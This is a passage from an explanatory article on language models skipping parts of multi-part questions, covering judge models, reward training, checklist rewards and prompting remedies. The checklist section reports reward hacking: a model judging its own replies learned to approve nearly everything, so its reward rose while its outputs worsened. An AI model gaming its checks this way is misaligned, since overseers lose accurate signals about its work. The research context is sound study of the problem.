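Medical notes are a closer comparison in one respect, because checking them depends on meaning. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judge models the transcript of a consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes were complete, some lacked one fact from the transcript, and others contained an added or altered fact. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the complete version, where 0.5 is chance.

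Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. In practice a judge is given only one note. Under that condition, the strongest version flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes. A version based on a Gemini model did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with a missing fact and 1–4% of the complete ones, but it still missed most of the omissions.

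Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. They replaced it with a series of definite questions, telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Done in a single request, this caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

The judge also needed to reason. With the same prompt but no reasoning, it scored 0.55, barely better than chance. The experiment shows that listing and reasoning together improve detection. It gives less direct support to the explanation that a missing part leaves nothing to check.

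Judges did particularly badly when the note stated the missing fact again elsewhere. The error was mild, since the information was still there. Judges could also overlook a missing part of a merged answer in a similar way, but nobody has tested this. A reply that mentions beginners, starters and flat dough contains words from all of the baker's questions, even if it never says why this dough failed.

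The same weakness appears when models review answer keys. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and compared how often models objected to these lists and to correct ones. Planting extra answers raised the rate of objections by 30 percentage points, while planting omissions raised it by only 9, which could be due to chance. Letting a model propose more answers and verify them itself didn't repair its lists. This is one of the few tests of models correcting gaps in their own work, but it used sets of answers rather than replies to several questions.

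More recent models show the same pattern with short arguments. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took explanations of moral judgements about pictures and removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They later tested six models on the altered explanations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models found 30–68% of the missing steps, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details. Their success with missing steps was also erratic. In a smaller test with five attempts at each item, 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five.

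In that study, detection of missing steps rose from 31% with a general prompt to 79% with one that described the types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. Changing the wording had no such benefit for Fox's judges. The difference may arise because a short argument with a missing step can look incomplete by itself, whereas a medical note missing one fact still reads normally.

A reply without its second answer also reads normally, but the omission can be found by comparing the reply with the user's message. A model that lists the baker's three questions in its reasoning trace can check its reply for an answer to each one. That should be far easier than checking a consultation for two or three dozen facts. No study described here had a model check its own reply to a compound question, so how often models do this successfully is unknown.

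### How one score can reward an incomplete reply

Training could make omissions rare by penalising them, but a single score for the whole reply allows other qualities to outweigh a missing part. Reward models commonly turn the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

Suppose reply A is the one described earlier, which has detailed paragraphs on yeast and starters but doesn't say how the loaf would turn out. Reply B answers all three questions in plain sentences. If the detail adds two points and the omission subtracts one, A scores one point higher than B and wins 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, but A would still be favored on any scale where its style adds more points than its omission subtracts.

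Further training then makes replies like A more likely. In the basic method that Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva describe, the size of the push depends on the score of the whole text:

change in the model ∝ *R* × Σᵢ ∇ log P(*t*ᵢ)

Here *R* is the score, *t*ᵢ is a token in the reply, and ∇ log P(*t*ᵢ) is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that token more likely. Every token, including the end token, gets the same credit. If A gets a high score, training makes its early ending more likely along with its good paragraphs. Newer methods may compare several replies before assigning credit, but a score for the whole reply still doesn't show which part is missing.

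Preference training can mathematically reward omissions, but it is a conjecture that it does so in current chatbots. Lambert describes raters' preference for longer replies, but this would discourage an omission only if it made the reply shorter, and A is longer than B. Preference training also can't fully explain weak parts, since OLMo 3 shortened its reasoning in multi-question prompts before that stage. Some developers avoid the trade-off by rewarding a reply only if it meets every item on a checklist.

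### Whether graders penalise missing content

How much training penalizes an omission depends on whether the grader detects it. Harada and colleagues compared a judge model, GPT-4o, with a program that checked each instruction in their writing test. The figures are the share of responses that each judged to follow every instruction.

| Instructions | Program | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
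| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten instructions, at least two thirds of the responses that the judge credited with following all of them had broken at least one. The judge also missed most of the decline in fully compliant responses between five instructions and ten. If failures are independent, the program's figures imply that responses broke each instruction about 10% of the time in lists of five and 14% in lists of ten. The judge's figures imply about 4% in both. Training a model on such verdicts would do little to correct its higher failure rate on longer lists.

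This comparison shows that a judge can be too lenient about lists of requirements. It is only indirect evidence about skipped questions, because many of the instructions were about things like length and punctuation, which are tedious to check by reading, whereas an unanswered question should be easier to spot. GPT-4o is also an old judge, but a newer one can be lenient too, as Mohammadi found when a stronger model regraded the replies in the partial-knowledge pilot.

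People don't reliably notice omissions either. Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether it contained an error.

| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell by about 0.4 points for a missing step and by about a full point for an invented detail. If raters in preference training react the same way, inventing something would lower a model's ratings more than leaving something out. But some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Fox and colleagues cite a study of drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. People may therefore be no worse in general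 at noticing omissions than factual errors, even if they miss most omissions.

Neither study asked people to choose between two replies to the same compound question. That comparison might make an omission easier to see, because the other reply may contain the missing answer. Even experts can find an incomplete answer persuasive. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that subtle omissions could do as much harm as major ones, because the answers seemed informative enough.

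Gaps can also enter training through answer keys that models write. Chen and colleagues compared models rewarded according to such keys with models trained on complete keys. Where a fixed rule determined every acceptable answer, the model-written keys lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, with a loss in all six pairs of training runs. On a vocabulary task the loss was 18.5 points, but that figure is less certain because the reference dictionary was incomplete.

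This shows that an incomplete key can make the trained model worse. The same could happen with compound questions if a model-written marking guide covered the baker's first and third questions but left out the second, because a reply with the same gap would get full marks. Nobody has measured how often marking guides leave out a question the user asked, but researchers could do so without training a model, by comparing the guides with the users' messages.

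## What gets more of the parts answered

Sending a hard question in its own message is the best-supported remedy, at least when the question has a single right answer. Reminders, numbered lists and requests to check the reply take almost no effort, but the evidence for them comes mostly from work on formatting rules. Hou and colleagues compared four remedies on compound questions, but they scored the quality of the answers and did not count omissions.

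### Reminders

Mittal got models to follow a formatting rule much more often by changing how the prompt presented it. The new prompt gave the rule first, under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then the added task, and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. The table shows how often the models followed the rule with each prompt.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
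|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 82.2% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 92.2% | 87.8% → 92.2% |
| One school maths problem | 83.6% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 91.5% | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

The improvement can't all be attributed to the reminder, because the new prompt also dropped the original writing task and kept only its rule. With one maths problem, the average reply shrank from 624 tokens to 317. The models had less to do, and they could no longer apply the rule only to the first piece of writing, as in the rap that ended with "Peace!".

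Mittal's experiment with several rules is a cleaner test because it added or removed only the closing reminder. The prompts had one to five rules and up to three maths problems. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect in individual conditions ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss, but each condition had only ten prompts, so a 20-point loss is about two replies.

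A reminder may help more if it repeats the requirements. *Instruction Capacity* describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which a user asks about images over as many as 20 turns and sets up to six rules during the conversation. Repeating all the rules at the end raised the share of rules that models followed by 22.3 points on average. Much of that gain probably came because the models no longer had to search the conversation for the rules. Someone who scatters questions through a long email could get a similar benefit by listing them at the end, but the baker's three questions are already next to each other.

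Repeating an instruction does not always help either. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) placed the same rule at different points in a technical specification. Moving the rule to a better place raised compliance from 23% to 42%, but stating it in both places worked less well than stating it only in the better one. Placement affected only one of the two implementers of the specification, so the result may not hold generally.

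### Numbered questions and running prose

No published test seems to have given models the same questions both as a numbered list and as running prose. The nearest is Eliav's essay experiment, which presented the same rules as a formatted list, as plain lines, as prose and as a table.

With 40 or 80 rules, four of the five models followed rules written in prose about as well as rules on plain lines, with differences of around one percentage point or less. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed rules less often in prose, by 18 points with 40 rules and 11 points with 80. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like its private check of the rules, which is a different problem from overlooking a rule in a paragraph. The formatted list gave no model a reliable advantage over plain lines, and one Qwen model did up to 4.8 points worse with it.

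These results don't rule out that numbering helps with compound questions. A rule written in prose is still clearly a rule, but "and for rye?" at the end of a sentence may not look like a separate question. Numbering shows where each question starts. It also encourages a numbered reply, in which a missing answer is easy to see. The sentence-labelling tests give some indirect support, since models were more accurate when every text had its own line.

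### Step-by-step prompting, decomposition and fine-tuning

Hou and colleagues tried their four remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM2.5 7B:

- Step-by-step prompting encourages the model to reason before it answers.
- Explicit decomposition tells the model to split the message into its questions, answer each in turn and combine the answers.
- Worked examples show the model other compound questions with good answers.
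- Fine-tuning trains the model further on compound questions. The team used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

The team used 70% of the messages of each type in each subset for training (1,050 of the 1,500 in total) and the other 30% for testing (450). Fine-tuning scored highest on most dimensions.

It also had an advantage over the prompts because the training and test messages came from the same generator, and GPT-4o had drafted the reference answers for both. A model trained on those answers could learn their length and style, which would raise its win rate even if it skipped as many questions as before.

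The training did little harm to the models' other abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam, went from 67.8% to 67.7%, and InternLM's score on school maths problems rose from 74.0% to 81.5%. A company that runs its own open model could therefore use this training, but a chatbot user can't.

Decomposition also can't supply facts that a model doesn't know. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 multi-hop questions in three ways: directly, with a correct list of steps to answer in one reply, and one step per prompt, with the model's earlier answers filled in. People had checked every list of steps, so a bad plan couldn't cause a failure. The table gives accuracy on FRAMES, one of the six question sets.

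| Model | Asked directly | All steps in one prompt | One prompt per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 72.0% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.4% | 72.1% | 65.9% |

The steps helped the weaker models combine facts they had already learned, but Llama 3.3 70B still got about 60% of the questions wrong. The three strongest models gained little or did worse. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that these models already work out the steps on their own.

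The parts of a compound question are already in the message, so decomposition helps even less with planning. It might still stop a model from skipping a part, but multi-hop questions can't test that.

The team found that decomposition could also help detect errors. When a model's direct answer and its step-by-step answer disagreed, the direct answer was much more likely to be wrong, so the model could say "I don't know" instead. This caught errors better than the standard methods the team compared it with. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct direct answers were in some cases over 50 times as common when the two answers agreed as when they disagreed, though part of that ratio only reflects how often the answers agree. The method needs at least two prompts per question, so it makes most sense for parts where a mistake would be serious.

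### Asking the questions separately

Separate prompts cost more, because the user or the software has to repeat the background each time. For each model, Wang and colleagues looked for the largest batch of classification problems it could answer with at least 95% of its single-problem accuracy. Batches of that size cut costs by 31% to 82% compared with separate prompts. The baker, whose background fits in a sentence, would save less.

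Separate prompts can also produce answers that contradict each other. When Wang and colleagues had models list the texts in each class, accuracy was about 20 points lower with one prompt per class than with a single prompt for all the classes. With separate prompts, the models almost always put some texts in two classes, and they left more texts unclassified. With a single prompt, the model has its earlier lists in context when it writes the later ones.

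*Multi-Task Inference* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that strong models did better when they got related tasks together. Its 5,000 test items each had two or three related sub-tasks, and an item counted as correct only if the model got all of them right.

| Model | Sub-tasks asked one at a time | Sub-tasks asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 8.7% | 18.0% |
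| GPT-3.5 | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Tülu 30B | 6.8% | 3.0% |

Asking for everything together was also about 1.5 times as fast. The team examined 107 items that GPT-4 got right only when it saw the sub-tasks together. In 25%, GPT-4 gave no answer to a sub-task asked separately, apparently because none seemed right, but picked one when the next sub-task showed that an answer must exist. In another 8%, it gave several answers instead of one when asked separately. When it saw the sub-tasks together, it used information from a later one in 6% of the items and planned ahead in 3%. The other 58% showed no clear pattern.

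Much of the identifiable benefit therefore came from clues about what kind of answer the test required. When the sub-tasks were translations and summaries, which offer few such clues about each other, GPT-4 did about equally well with joint and separate prompts, and most of the smaller models did better with separate ones. On a set of open-ended requests, GPT-4 acted as the judge and chose the joint answers 58% of the time on average, with the widest margin when it judged its own answers.

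Newer results are less favourable to asking questions together. Hou and colleagues got better answers when they asked questions separately, though the doubts about length and extraction described earlier apply here. In the revised version of their study, they asked the separate questions one at a time in a continuing conversation. This keeps the connections between the questions, because the model can still see its earlier answers.

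Hiding those connections seems to hurt even strong models. Madhwal and colleagues tested prompts that each gave one step without the original question or the other steps. Across the three strongest models and six question sets, these prompts did worse than one prompt containing all the steps in 16 of 18 comparisons. The combined prompts also included a few worked examples, which may account for some of the difference.

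A hard part that doesn't depend on the others can go in a new chat, where it is the only question. A part that depends on an earlier answer should come later in the same chat, or the user should copy that answer into a new chat along with the question.

### Grouping questions by how much company they can stand

Asking each question separately wastes reasoning on the easy ones. To reduce this, Li and colleagues used large groups for questions the model can still answer with a smaller thinking budget, and small groups or single-question prompts for those that need more.

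For each question, their method picks the group size *k* with the highest value of

expected change in accuracy + λ × share of tokens saved

The possible group sizes were 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20. The number λ sets how much accuracy the method will give up to save tokens. The team chose the largest λ that kept the expected average loss of accuracy to about half a percentage point. The method then packs the questions into as few prompts as possible without putting any question in a group larger than its limit. For example, six questions with a limit of six and one question with a limit of one would need two prompts instead of seven.

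This cut the tokens the models wrote by 43% on average, while accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The average excludes the olympiad problems, because the method kept nearly all of those separate. Savings were 68–74% on simple facts and common-sense questions and about 32% on the other sets. On hard science questions, Claude Opus 5 wrote 24% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Random groups of six saved only 18% and lost 0.9 points.

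But someone has to find out which questions are fragile by running each one many times in groups of different sizes. The 43% doesn't count those runs, so the method is worthwhile only if the same questions come up repeatedly. Li and colleagues also trained a simple predictor that estimates fragility from a question's wording. It saved 31% on average and lost no more than half a point on any set, but it saved only 9% on the science questions and 4% on the mixed competition problems. For Claude Opus 5, it saved almost nothing and lost 2 points.

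A person can roughly apply the same idea by sending the quick questions together and the hard one alone. They may guess wrong about which questions to separate, because the fragile ones differ from one model to another.

### Checking and revising a draft

Software can also have a model revise its reply before the user sees it. Elder and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on prompts with two to ten instructions. In the method that used the least computation, a judge model lists the instructions that the draft broke, and a model rewrites the draft to fix them. In the most effective method, the model rewrites the draft five times, and the judge picks the version that seems to follow the most instructions. A third method fixes each violation separately and merges the results, which took much more computation for a small gain.

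Picking the best of five rewrites of a draft raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points when the prompt had two instructions and up to 4 when it had ten. For Llama 3.3 70B with ten instructions, the share rose from 66% to 70%. Five rewrites also beat five fresh replies to the original prompt, which supports the view that fixing a draft is easier than getting it right the first time. Telling the model why the draft had broken an instruction made the rewrites slightly worse.

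The judge limited the gain because it was right about an instruction only 73% of the time. A program that picked perfectly from the same kind of rewrites reached 75%. Revising a reply to fit the formatting rules also sometimes made it stop addressing the user's request, in up to 7 of 538 cases.

Models are poor at noticing gaps unless told what to look for, so a judge checking for unanswered questions would first need to list the questions in the message. Elder and colleagues didn't test such a check.

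More reasoning before the reply may also help models answer more of the parts. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests with at least six instructions and counted a reply as successful only if it met every requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 67% of the single-message requests with minimal reasoning and 79% with full reasoning. GPT-5 rose from 81% to 87%, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 82% to 83%. The extra reasoning makes the user wait longer and uses more tokens.

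### Training with a checklist

To keep good style from outweighing a missing answer, some developers break the request into a checklist and have a judge model mark each item. In Dash, Clavier and colleagues' *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is the share of items that the reply satisfies:

*R* = (1/*K*) Σₖ *c*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of items, and *c*ₖ is 1 if the judge accepts item *k* and 0 if not. A checklist for the baker's message could have three items: a likely cause, a description of the baked loaf, and a choice between dry yeast and a starter. A reply that leaves out only the description of the loaf gets 2/3, however good its paragraphs on yeast are.

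Partial credit helps the model learn when none of its replies is complete, because a reply that answers two questions still scores higher than a reply that answers only one. But it can also reward leaving a question out. If the model's replies to the baker average 1/2, a reply that scores 2/3 is above average, so training makes it more likely. An all-or-nothing reward would avoid this by giving every incomplete reply 0, but then the model would learn nothing until it happened to write a complete one.

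Averaging several verdicts also reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4*K*) for *K* items, or about 0.08 for three, compared with up to 0.25 for a single yes-or-no verdict. But a judge that tends to accept incomplete answers makes correlated mistakes, and a longer list doesn't fix that.

Dash and colleagues improved scores on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, by up to 11.1 points. But when they let the model judge its own replies without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. The model had learned to approve almost everything, so its reward went up while its replies got worse.

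He and colleagues trained one model to write checklists and another to apply them, using lists and verdicts from human experts. They also added criteria to discourage replies that exploit the checklist. Their method raised Llama 4 Maverick's AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points. According to *Instruction Capacity*, the method rewards a reply only if it satisfies every item on the checklist, whereas *Soft-SVeRL* gives partial credit.

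Models exploiting the checks is still a concern in newer work. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares a corrected training method, CALIF, with an existing one. Across five model configurations, CALIF's replies won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222. These results suggest that CALIF's replies were better overall, but they don't measure how many requirements or questions the replies covered.

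None of these three projects is aimed at compound questions. The requests in AdvancedIF combine instructions on matters such as tone, format, length and spelling, and its writers avoided overlap with other abilities such as factual accuracy. Dash and colleagues mention answering a substantive question as one possible requirement, but they trained and tested on IFEval-style instructions. The same reward would work for compound questions if the checklist had one item for every question the user asked. Hou's fine-tuning is closer, but it trains the model on examples and has no separate reward for each part.

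### The baker's message, rewritten

The baker can use the cheap remedies in a single message:

> My bread dough has been in a cool kitchen for three hours and hasn't risen. I used dry yeast from a packet that has been open for months. Please answer these three questions, and number your answers to match:
>
> 1. Why didn't the dough rise?
> 2. What would the loaf be like if I baked this dough now?
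> 3. Is dry yeast or a sourdough starter better for a beginner, and why?
>
> If you can't answer one of them from what I've told you, say what else you need to know. Check that you've answered all three before you finish.

The background gives the model a basis for its diagnosis, and the second question no longer depends on the word "it". Asking what the loaf would be like makes "Don't bake it, start again" an obviously incomplete answer. The sentence about missing information lets the model decline openly instead of guessing, as a similar instruction did in Mohammadi's pilot. The final reminder has the weakest support and is the first thing to cut if the message is too long.

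There is little reason to split these three questions up. They are easy, and the answer to the first may affect the third, since a beginner with a cold kitchen and old yeast might need different advice. If the baker also wants to adapt a recipe, that question can go in a new chat:

> My bread recipe has 500 g of flour, 325 g of water, 7 g of dry yeast and 10 g of salt. I want to halve it and use water equal to 75% of the flour's weight. How much of each ingredient do I need? Please show your working.

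This message includes everything the calculation needs, so nothing is lost by sending it in a separate chat. The correct answer is 250 g of flour and 187.5 g of water. A current model would probably get that right in the longer message too, but there is more reason to use a separate chat when the calculation is harder.

If the numbered reply still leaves out the second question, the baker can ask it again in the same chat. The model will then have only one question to answer, and the chat will still contain the background and the model's diagnosis.
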